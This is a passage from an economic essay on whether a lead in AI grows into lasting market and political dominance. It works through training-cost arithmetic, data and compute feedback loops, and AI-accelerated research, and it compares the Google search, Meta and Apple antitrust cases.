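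Thierer told Congress that AI systems have strong economies of scale and become more valuable as more people use them. He was arguing against a patchwork of state laws, but the same effects could protect a leader without any help from government. He also believes that incumbents often write the rules, so he accepts the political link in Zingales's circle. Thierer's remedy is for government to have fewer favours to give, while the critics of dominance also want to weaken the firms that seek them. His position is also in tension with Schumpeter's, because a company that expects to lose its lead within months has little time to capture a regulator.

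The remaining disagreements are mostly about facts:

1. Does a lead in AI grow? One camp expects today's revenue, data and computing power to give the leader a better model tomorrow. The other expects rivals to copy or overtake it first.
2. How well does market power convert into political power? Large profits can pay for a lot of lobbying, but rival companies, other industries and angry voters may push the other way.
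3. How dependent do customers and governments become? If they can change suppliers cheaply, a firm gains little from having so many of them. If they cannot, even a strict regulator may hesitate to disrupt its services.
4. Do dominant firms weaken workers' bargaining power? They might hold down wages and resist unions, which would remove a source of organised opposition, or they might have to compete so hard for staff that pay rises.
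5. How strong are the remaining checks? Courts, competition authorities and elections can all limit a firm's power, but they may act too slowly or give way under pressure.

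## Whether a lead in AI grows inside the market

For about two months, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI runs and which combines many tests of AI models into one number. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked it first in mid-September 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 to Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

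If a lead in AI reinforced itself, we would expect the same company to pull further ahead with each new model, which isn't currently happening. But a company can lose first place in model performance and still keep its lead in customers, chips or cash. Those leads could grow through five feedback loops, involving user data, revenue, the products people already use, common ownership of several layers of the AI supply chain, and AI's contribution to AI research. Several of these loops depend on AI's unusual cost structure.

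### One training bill, many users

A frontier model costs a great deal before the first customer arrives, and each extra customer then costs comparatively little. Vipra and Korinek add a third cost, for each version that a developer adapts to a particular client. Leaving that aside, suppose two labs each spend $2 billion a year on training and charge users $60 a year:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
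| Users | 100 million | 10 million |
| Training cost per user | $20 | $200 |
| Running cost per user | $20 | $20 |
| Total cost per user | $40 | $220 |
| Yearly profit or loss | $2 billion profit | $1.6 billion loss |

Lab A could double its training budget out of profit, or cut its price to $40 and break even while Lab B lost $180 on every user. Vipra and Korinek think such savings from scale tend to make the market for the most capable models a natural monopoly.

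Lab A's advantage shrinks if training gets cheaper. If Lab B learns to train an equally good model for a tenth of the cost, its training bill falls to $20 per user and its total cost matches Lab A's. The advantage also shrinks if users cost more to serve. An AI agent that works on a task for hours uses far more computing power than a chatbot answering a question. If running the model cost $200 per user, Lab A would spend $220 and Lab B $400, so Lab B's costs would be less than twice Lab A's instead of more than five times.

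### What user data adds

A popular model gives its developer more conversations to learn from. The developer can use them to improve the model, which attracts more users. *Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, lists this feedback loop among the forces that could tip the market towards one or a few firms, but it describes network effects as weaker for AI models than for social media.

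Extra data helps a company less the more it already has. If a developer asks users which of two answers they prefer, 10,000 replies are enough to estimate the split to within about 1 percentage point, and a million replies to within about 0.1. That improvement of less than a point will rarely change what the developer does. Having more data matters more for rare problems. A problem that comes up once in a million conversations appears about 1,000 times in a billion but only about ten times in ten million, which may be too few to learn from.

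Developers can also improve a model without many users. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can often check whether code runs or a sum is right, so the developer needs chips and good problems more than customers. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that suggest how much this stage can add. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text. The finished models scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index.

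OpenAI has the largest public audience, but Anthropic had the highest-scoring model in November 2026. This is a crude test of whether data from more users produces a better model, because a programmer's corrections may improve a model more than a thousand requests for recipes would. The best experiments on the value of user data come from search engines.

### Whether revenue buys a lasting lead

In the revenue loop, a lab with more customers can afford more computing power, which it uses to train a better model and serve still more customers. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so a lab without enough computing power may have to turn customers away.

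But a lead in chips is expensive to keep. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a company with 30% of the world's AI computing power would fall to about 9% if it bought no chips for a year. Growth may have slowed. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

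Newer chips are also better at running AI agents, which is the most valuable work. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Epoch AI's Li, reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. This favours whoever can pay for chips now over whoever bought the most two years ago. It helps a leader whose revenue is still growing, but also a newcomer with rich investors.

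The link from computing power to a better model is harder to judge. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for GPT-6 Astra, and the seven highest are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Yet neither xAI nor Meta led the capabilities index in the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic, which did, has no model among the seven. The comparison is incomplete because about half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

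Anthropic gave a partial explanation in December 2026, when Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of the computation used had typically been too high.

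If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. Many companies can raise that much. In 2024, INET cited projections that training costs would reach a billion dollars within a few years. If competing required billion-dollar runs, the market would be much harder to enter.

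Money still matters. The $140 million excludes staff, data and failed experiments, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A rich lab can test more ideas at a realistic scale and so find more of the better methods. Its advantage then depends on how long it can keep those methods to itself.

Comparing China with the United States gives a rough idea of how much of a lead chips alone can provide. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. The true difference in computing power may be smaller. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

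### Free models and falling prices

Many of those Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so anyone can download and run them. These models limit what a lab can charge for a closed model, whose weights it keeps private. Suppose a bank can run an open model for $1 per task, and a better closed model would save it another $3 of staff time. The bank will pay at most $4 per task for the closed model. If a new open model costs the same to run but halves that saving, the limit falls to $2.50. The leading lab therefore has to keep improving its model to hold its price.

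Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, a free, open-weight Chinese model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. GLM used the fixes to identify the weaknesses and built working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each and without human help. It failed with Google's Chrome. Bogaart and colleagues note that such attacks used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model.

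In a memo leaked in May 2023, a senior Google engineer argued that no significant barrier to entry protected Google or OpenAI. Vipra and Korinek disagreed. They expected high barriers at the frontier, but intense competition behind it. Their prediction about competition behind the frontier has held up. INET counted 14 companies that had passed the original GPT-4 by October 2024, 19 months after its release. But the frontier itself has been more crowded than they expected, at least by the OECD's count of eight developers.

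Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. On the developer gateway that CCIA studied, the three largest American developers' share fell by more than half in a year. The link between a good model and lasting profit therefore seems weak, which dampens every feedback loop that needs profit to continue.

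But low prices can also drive out competitors. INET compares the market of 2024 to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of similar products undercut each other until price equals marginal cost. A lab that sells at marginal cost earns nothing to cover training, so it survives only as long as investors or another line of business pay for it. Open-weight developers have the same problem, since they give away what they spent the most to make. A developer that gets ahead may also stop publishing its weights, and its last free model would then put less pressure on other developers' prices as it aged.

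### Defaults and personal agents

Most people use whatever assistant is already on their phone or in their office software. A company that controls those products can put its assistant in front of users even if it doesn't have the best model, and use the income to improve the assistant. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) applies this argument to agents that book travel, buy groceries and answer email. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents for the general public since mid-2026.

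By Colville's count, Google's assistant draws on 29 of the company's own products, including Gmail, Maps, Chrome and the Android operating system, and Microsoft's draws on 18. An agent that already has access to someone's calendar, email and payment details can do more on its first day than one that has to request access to each. It also learns its user's habits over time, so someone who switches to a competitor has to teach the new agent from the beginning.

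Colville expects a dominant agent to earn money from sellers as well. If most people shop through one agent, shops have to be on it, and its owner can charge them commission or favour those that pay for advertising. The owner could spend that income on improving the agent or making it the default in more places. Colville thinks control over the news people see could also give the owner political power.

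There is good evidence that the big platforms have the means to do this, but much less evidence that it works. OpenAI built the most popular assistant without owning a phone or an operating system, while Apple, which owns both, is still struggling to make its assistant Siri work well. Being the default seems to help a decent product much more than a bad one. Colville also wrote his article to present a report by the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, and counting connected products doesn't show how many people stay because of them.

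Agents might even make switching easier. Moving years of photos, contacts and subscriptions from one company to another is tedious for a person but is the sort of task an agent can do. A platform owner has a reason to prevent this, for example by refusing rival agents access to its email service, so the strength of the loop depends on whether such refusals are possible and legal. Personal agents are too new for anyone to know how often their users leave.

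### Owning the chips, the cloud and the model

Vipra and Korinek listed the large technology companies with stakes in AI labs in 2023. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Google's parent company had invested in Anthropic. Hugging Face, where developers share open models, had eight such investors, including Nvidia, Google and Amazon. INET worries that a company with both a cloud service and an AI model could shut out competing labs by refusing them computing power or giving them worse terms.

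Refusing a customer costs a cloud company money, so it will not always want to do it. Suppose a cloud company with its own AI lab earns $1.5 billion a year from renting computing power to a rival lab. If it cut the rival off and the rival had to close, the rival's customers would be worth $6 billion a year in profit to the labs that took them over. If six labs remained and shared the customers equally, the cloud company's lab would gain $1 billion a year, less than the income the company lost. If only two remained, its lab would gain $3 billion, and cutting off the rival would be profitable.

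So common ownership may do little harm while there are many labs but become dangerous once there are few. A shortage of chips makes it dangerous sooner, because the cloud company loses almost nothing by refusing a rival if it can rent the same chips to someone else the next day. Sevilla estimates that demand does exceed supply.

For now, the cloud companies mostly do the opposite. Google, for example, sells OpenAI's models through its cloud. Owning a share of a successful competitor is also a hedge, since the investor profits whichever model wins. The hedge protects the investor very well even if a different lab takes the lead every few months, which fits AI Now's claim that the house always wins. It protects any particular lab much less.

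### AI that speeds up AI research

INET also describes "intelligence feedback loops", in which the leading lab uses its best AI to build the next one faster. In 2024 this was mostly theoretical. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

Writing code faster doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, because researchers may still have to wait for experiments to finish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, therefore spent months inside Anthropic trying to measure the pace of progress. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an article from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.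 Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. In their own models, the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 had been at most 4%.

Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has probably already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

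Whether such progress keeps accelerating depends on a quantity that economists call r, which works much like the loop gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual estimate:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Once AI does the research, better algorithms add to research input because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. Here r is the percentage gain in efficiency from a 1% increase in research input. If r is 1.2, a 10% increase in input yields a 12% gain in efficiency, which yields another 14.4%, and so on. If r is 0.8, the gains shrink to 8% and then 6.4%, and the acceleration gradually stops.

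Companies could easily overestimate r. Some methods work much better in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the measured gain comes from having bought more chips. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, which suggests a gain of about 3.3 times. But at the 2025 scale, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient as the old. Davidson guesses that the correction is small, but he can't check because companies don't publish the figures.

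#### Why faster progress may not widen the gap

A high value of r would mean that AI progress accelerates, but the leader would not necessarily increase its lead, because its rivals can use AI for research too. Suppose the leader is ahead by three months of ordinary progress and now works at twice the old speed, while a rival works at one and a half times the old speed. After six months, the leader has made twelve months of ordinary progress and the rival nine, so the lead has doubled to six months. If the rival also works at double speed, the lead stays at three months.

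OpenAI has apparently sped up as well. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the company's published figures on how well 13 of its models, before reinforcement learning, predicted a fixed sample of its code. Since February 2026 the prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025. The figures make it unlikely that Anthropic is the only lab moving faster, although better prediction is not the same as greater capability.

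Even if a follower stays the same amount of time behind, the leader's advantage can grow when progress speeds up. A three-month lead makes a lab about 19% more efficient than its follower if efficiency doubles every year, but twice as efficient if it doubles every three months. The follower would then need twice the computing power to match the leader's model, and customers might care much more about having that model.

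A lab can also keep its best model for its own researchers. Faisal notes that Anthropic's most capable system in December 2026 was used internally and not sold as a product. When a lab sells its best model to everyone, its competitors' programmers get much of the same help as its own. The longer it holds a model back, the more of the speed-up it keeps to itself.

Ideas do leak, however, and Anthropic acts as though leaks would help its competitors. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover warn that others could steal or learn of algorithmic advances that a lab has made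 but not yet used. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a system that outperforms human researchers, and perhaps its weights.

Researchers who change jobs also take ideas with them. Ideas may spread less this way if Lifland and colleagues are right that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably surpass the best human researchers during 2027. A lab that relied on AI researchers would lose fewer secrets to departing staff, and a newcomer could no longer catch up by hiring a dozen of the right people.

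The leading labs might also slow the loop themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that labs wait a set number of days before using a new model that advances the frontier for AI research. In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. A delay gives other labs time to catch up if only one lab observes it, but could preserve the existing order if they all do.

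### What a bust would do

All five loops assume that money keeps flowing into AI. But Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the American financial panic of 1893, railways with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined many of them into a few large systems.

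The two labs in the table show why a big firm would be the natural buyer. Lab B loses $1.6 billion a year and closes when its investors lose patience. Lab A has already paid for its own training, so each customer it takes over brings in $60 a year and costs $20 to serve. Taking over all 10 million customers would add $400 million a year to its profit. A smaller lab would gain less from them if it also had to raise money for its own training. American merger law also makes some allowance for buying a company that would otherwise fail, so the authorities could allow a purchase in a bust that they might block in a boom.

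In *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Big Tech Will Be Scarier Than Ever*, Blakeley (2026) likewise expects a crash to concentrate power in the big technology companies. But that depends partly on who has cash when prices are low. In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) compares AI to the fibre-optic networks that telecoms companies overbuilt in the late 1990s. He thinks investors could suffer huge losses while utilities and infrastructure funds buy assets cheaply. If such buyers rented out data centres to anyone who paid, a new lab could get computing power for much less than it costs today.

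Wheeler's outcome is most likely if the bust ruins the independent labs but spares the companies with profits from advertising, software or shopping. A deeper crash would hurt those companies too, because they paid for many of the data centres. Neither is happening while demand for tokens exceeds supply, but the possibility of a bust is a reason not to assume that today's crowded market will stay crowded.

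### Which layers look entrenched, and how to find out

Chips look like the most entrenched layer, especially manufacturing, because ASML and TSMC have little competition and a rival cannot copy a factory the way it can copy a training method. Nvidia's lead in chip design looks less secure. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in them within one quarter of 2026, according to Bogaart and colleagues. That weakens Nvidia but strengthens Google, which already has a cloud, a model and 29 products to put the model in.

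Cloud computing is the next most entrenched, since the same three companies have stayed on top while the lead in models changed hands. Models behind the frontier look least entrenched, because developers keep releasing free ones. Frontier models are contested today, but the research loop could change that market fastest. It is too early to say how entrenched personal agents will be.

Better data could settle much of this. Davidson wants companies to study the research loop by testing each year's new methods at the previous year's scale. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of research done by AI and how a lab divides its computing power. If several labs reported these measurements in the same way, and also disclosed how far their internal models were ahead of their public ones, outsiders could see whether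 the leader's speed-up was larger than its rivals'.

A developer could measure the data loop by training the same model with 1%, 10% and 100% of its user data and comparing the results. For agents, researchers could compare people whose phone came with one installed with people who had to choose one, and see how many in each group still used the same agent a year later. Studying the effects of common ownership would require contract terms that are now private. If a cloud company made outside labs wait longer for new chips than its own lab when both paid the same price, that would be much stronger evidence of foreclosure than shared investments alone.

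## What search engines, social networks and app stores have shown

Digital platforms are the best-documented test of whether dominance reinforces itself, because courts have examined the companies' internal files and economists have run experiments on their users. The results differ between platforms. Google has led web search for more than 15 years, Meta has had to compete with TikTok for its users' time, and Apple is still fighting over a payment rule that a judge struck down in 2021.

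### How the loop in search works

Suppose someone searches for "jaguar speed", skips two links about cars and clicks on one about the animal. If enough people do the same, the search engine moves that link to the top. Better results attract more users, whose clicks improve the results further. More searches also bring in more advertising money, which the company can spend on becoming the default search engine, the one a phone or browser uses unless its owner changes the setting. Being the default brings in still more searches. In *Plaintiffs' Remedies Closing Argument* (2025), the US Department of Justice drew Google's business as this kind of circle, running through defaults, searches, data, quality and money.

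According to *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), a federal judge's opinion on how to restore competition in search, Google paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to companies that distribute its search engine, such as Apple, phone makers and browser developers. That was about 18% of its $146 billion in advertising revenue. The disputed contracts covered half of all US searches. Another 20% came from people who had downloaded Google's own browser, Chrome, where Google is also the default. Competitors could therefore reach only about 30% of searches without first persuading someone to change a setting.

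Google also received many searches that Microsoft's Bing did not. In a sample of 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Bing over seven days, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

In August 2024 the judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. American law allows a company to have a monopoly, but not to keep it by shutting out competitors. Mehta found that Google's exclusive contracts closed off much of the market, denied rivals the searches they needed to improve, and discouraged others from investing. The contracts also let Google raise the price of text advertisements, and it spent the extra profit on the next round of contracts. This reinforcing loop is much like the one Zingales describes, except that it runs through contracts instead of politics.

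Google's share of searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, nearly halving its rivals' combined share. But Judge Amit Mehta also found that Google had the best search engine, and that Microsoft had fallen behind partly because it missed the shift to mobile phones. Google objected that nobody had calculated how much of its data and revenue came from the illegal contracts, but Mehta replied that the law did not require such precision.

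### Paying people to leave Google

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied why people use Google by paying some of them to stop. In March and April 2024 they recruited American computer users, who installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The final sample had 1,461 people. The researchers assigned the Google users among them to groups at random:

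- One group had to choose a default search engine and got instructions for changing it. Only 1.2% switched to Bing.
- Another group could earn a payment, usually $10, by using Bing for two weeks, after which they had to choose. With $10 on offer, 58% switched, and a third of those stayed with Bing when the payments ended. About 19% of the people offered $10 therefore chose Bing after trying it.
- A third group could earn $10 by switching for two days, and nobody reminded them to switch back. Of the 81% who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later. When the researchers asked people why they had stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or had been too lazy.

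For some of the people using Bing, the extension also reversed the order of the results on each page, so the least relevant came first. They rated Bing's results as worse, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

The researchers then used these responses to estimate a model of how people choose between Google and Bing on computers in the United States. It gives Google's share under various conditions, along with the yearly benefit to the average user compared with today:

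| Condition | Google's share | Benefit per user |
|---|---|---|
| Today's market | 88.9% | – |
| Everyone pays attention and can switch without effort | 89.1% | $5.47 |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are | 79.7% | $0.32 |
| Full attention, effortless switching and full knowledge | 75.8% | $5.92 |
| Chrome users must choose an engine at installation | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
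| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.1% | $0.06 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | $0.01 |

Google would keep about three quarters of the search market even if users were attentive and well informed, so most people do prefer it. Although 34% of users never reconsider their default search engine, most of them would choose Google anyway. Google gains more from users underestimating Bing, which by itself accounts for about 9 percentage points of Google's share. Removing every obstacle at once lowers that share by 13 points, because some people would switch only if they both discovered that they like Bing and got round to changing their default.

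Habit is harder to separate from learning. Among people who chose to stay with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. When the researchers treated the whole effect as habit, the market shares in their model barely changed.

The data loop was very weak. If Bing gains users, the extra data improves it, but this adds only about 1% to the original change in market share, which is a loop gain of roughly 0.01 (1 / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.01). Defaults have a much larger effect, mainly because people who never leave Google don't find out whether they would like another search engine.

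Google's share might have been lower than 76% if it had obeyed the law. The model starts from the quality of today's search engines, and Google built its own with years of revenue and data from default placements. A competitor with some of that money might have built a better product than Bing. The experiment also left out phones, where defaults may be harder to escape. The estimate of the value of data is the most speculative part, as Allcott and colleagues acknowledge. Microsoft supplied the data for that estimate. Three of the five researchers had previously worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google.

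### Where more data stops helping

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner test of how data affects search quality, using Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020, Cliqz ran the same 5,000 searches repeatedly without changing its algorithm, first with all its records of past clicks and then with smaller and smaller fractions of them, down to 0.1%. Nearly 600 people then rated results for about 500 of the searches, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

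Cliqz's results for popular searches were about as good as Google's, and they stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data. For rare searches, which made up 74% of the traffic, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. A newcomer could therefore match Google on a popular search such as "weather Berlin" and still give worse results for most searches. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

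Klein and colleagues conclude that competition won't increase unless large search engines share data, though this probably won't be enough. Allcott and colleagues find that sharing data would barely change Google's market share. The findings differ partly because Klein and colleagues studied Cliqz, which was tiny, while Allcott and colleagues studied Bing, which already has a lot of data. In Bing's records, each doubling of the number of past searches for a phrase raised the chance that someone clicked on the top result by about half a percentage point. With all of Google's data, that chance would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. Klein and colleagues also measured only the quality of the results, and better results gain a search engine little market share if people don't try it.

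### What the judge ordered

Mehta announced his remedies on 2 September 2025. He banned Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. He also ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its data on web pages and users' clicks, and to sell them search results while they develop their own technology. The restrictions last six years.

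The Justice Department had wanted much more, including a ban on payments for default placement and the sale of Chrome. Mehta thought a payment ban might backfire. Apple would probably keep Google as its default because its customers liked it, and Google would save tens of billions of dollars. If Apple chose another search engine, it would probably earn less and have less money for new products. He refused to force the sale of Chrome because Google's lawful successes had also contributed to its dominance, and because the browser relies heavily on Google's systems.

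Generative AI also influenced the decision. No witness at the 2023 trial had called it a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing did. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT was handling 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini about 140 million. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years. But Google's AI-written answers had increased its US searches by 1.5 to 2%.

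Mehta therefore applied the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini, so that Google could not use its power in search to take over the chatbot market. But he let the payments continue, because AI companies were in a better position to compete with Google than almost any search company had been in decades. He said he would reconsider if competition did not recover.

Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute argues in *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* (Brennan, 2025) that Google is exceptionally well placed to turn its search monopoly into dominance of generative AI. By late 2026 Google's assistant could draw on many of the company's other products, but it had neither the most users nor the best model. The evidence so far favours Mehta's decision, although a year is a short time to judge it.

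The Knight-Georgetown Institute objects in *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* that the remedies leave the payments at the centre of the case untouched. The experiment supports Mehta's caution to some extent, because making Bing the default everywhere would leave each user $73 a year worse off. It gives less support to his reliance on data sharing. In the model, the best way to reduce Google's share without hurting users is to let them try Bing for two weeks before they choose. That would be hard to arrange, and Mehta rejected choice screens of any kind, partly because courts try not to dictate how companies design their products.

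Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* reported in July 2026 that the authorities wanted to overturn the decision to allow payments. According to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states that joined the case argue that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google wants the court to throw out the whole monopoly finding. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides have jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026.

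### TikTok and the case against Meta

A social network has a stronger network effect than a search engine, and even Google could not overcome Facebook's. In 2011 Google launched Google+, a similar service backed by its money and huge audience, but too few people used it, and Google closed it to the public in 2019.

TikTok succeeded by recommending strangers' videos based on what each person watches, instead of depending on friends, so a new user with no contacts has plenty to watch within minutes. The network effect among friends still existed, but it protected a product that people were using less. By 2025 Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends.

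Those figures helped Meta win its case against the FTC. The agency had sued in December 2020, arguing that Meta had protected a monopoly in personal social networking by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It said apps like TikTok served a different purpose and belonged to a different market. Judge James Boasberg rejected that argument on 18 November 2025. He found that Meta's apps had become much more like TikTok and YouTube, and that people readily switched between them. When TikTok briefly shut down in the United States in January 2025, for example, use of Meta's apps jumped.

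The FTC had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling. Even if Meta had a monopoly in 2014 and used it to eliminate two competitors, the FTC would still have lost because the market had changed by 2025. The ruling is therefore good evidence that Meta's dominance did not last in the form the FTC described, but weaker evidence that buying Instagram and WhatsApp did no harm.

Unlike most start-ups, TikTok also had a parent company, China's ByteDance, that was already large and could pay for years of expansion. Meta copied TikTok's format with a feature called Reels and still has billions of users. TikTok's rise shows that a newcomer can get around a network effect by offering a different kind of product. It doesn't show that a newcomer could replace WhatsApp with a similar messaging app, because people still need their friends to be on the app they use for messaging.

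### Apple's App Store and European rules

An app store's apps attract users, who in turn attract developers. Apple also decides which apps people can install on an iPhone, and in most countries its own store is the only practical way to get them. Apple usually takes up to 30% of what people spend on digital goods inside apps.

In August 2020 Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, gave players a cheaper way to pay that bypassed Apple. Apple removed the game from its App Store, and Epic sued the same day. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected most of Epic's claims, including the claim that Apple was an illegal monopolist. But she ruled under California law that Apple could not stop developers from directing customers to other ways of paying.

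After Apple exhausted its appeals against that order in January 2024, it allowed developers to include such links but charged them up to 27% of the resulting sales. On a $10 purchase, Apple would take $2.70 instead of $3, so a developer who paid 30 cents for card processing would save nothing. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt of court and banned the new charge. Amazon soon added a button to the Kindle app that took readers to its website to buy books. An appeals court later upheld the contempt finding but said Apple could charge some fee. The US Supreme Court's calendar, *For the Session Beginning January 11, 2027* (2026), lists the case for argument on 11 January.

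The European Union has tried to avoid such long cases with the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers". Its main obligations took effect in March 2024. Apple must allow other app stores on iPhones, for example, and Google must share search data with competitors that ask for it. The law has produced some measurable changes:

- **Browsers:** Mozilla reported that daily use of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France after Apple had to show new users a choice of browsers. But Firefox started from a small base.
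- **App prices:** Some developers now pay Apple lower commissions. A study that Apple commissioned found that they had kept or raised the prices of about nine in ten products, so the developers seem to have gained more than their customers. The study covered only the first few months after each developer switched to the new terms.
- **Fines:** In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers told customers about cheaper offers, and Meta €200 million over how it obtained consent for personalised advertising.

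Choice screens seem to have less effect on which search engine people use. After an earlier European case, Google began showing Android users a choice of search engines, but Allcott and colleagues cite research that found only small effects. Similarly, few people in their own experiment chose Bing without having tried it. People may be more willing to try a new browser, or the doubling may only reflect how few iPhone owners used Firefox before.

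### How long the legal check takes

| Case | Conduct | Case begins | Ruling | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search, US | Exclusive default contracts for more than a decade | October 2020 | August 2024, illegal | Final judgment December 2025, now under appeal |
| Meta, US | Purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 | December 2020 | November 2025, no current monopoly proved | None; the FTC appealed in January 2026 |
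| Apple, US | Ban on directing users to other ways of paying | August 2020 | September 2021, illegal in California | Order in force January 2024, made effective by the contempt ruling of April 2025 |
| Apple, EU | Similar restrictions | March 2024 | April 2025, illegal | Apple announced new terms in June 2025, then appealed |

Google's case took just over five years from the lawsuit to the final judgment, and Epic waited almost as long for a remedy that worked. The European Commission reached a decision on Apple under the Digital Markets Act in about 13 months. That excludes the more than three years the law took to get from proposal to application, but later cases will not have to repeat that step.

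A judgment doesn't necessarily end the delay either. Google and the authorities are still arguing about what Google has to do, according to the Law360 article *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. American agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, Law360 reports in *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

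The harm from delay depends on how long each round of the feedback loop takes. With a loop gain of 1.2, each round multiplies a firm's lead by 1.2, so during a five-year court case the lead grows about 2.5-fold if a round takes a year and about 6.2-fold if it takes six months. If the gain is well below 1, competition erodes most of the lead before the court rules.

### What carries over to AI

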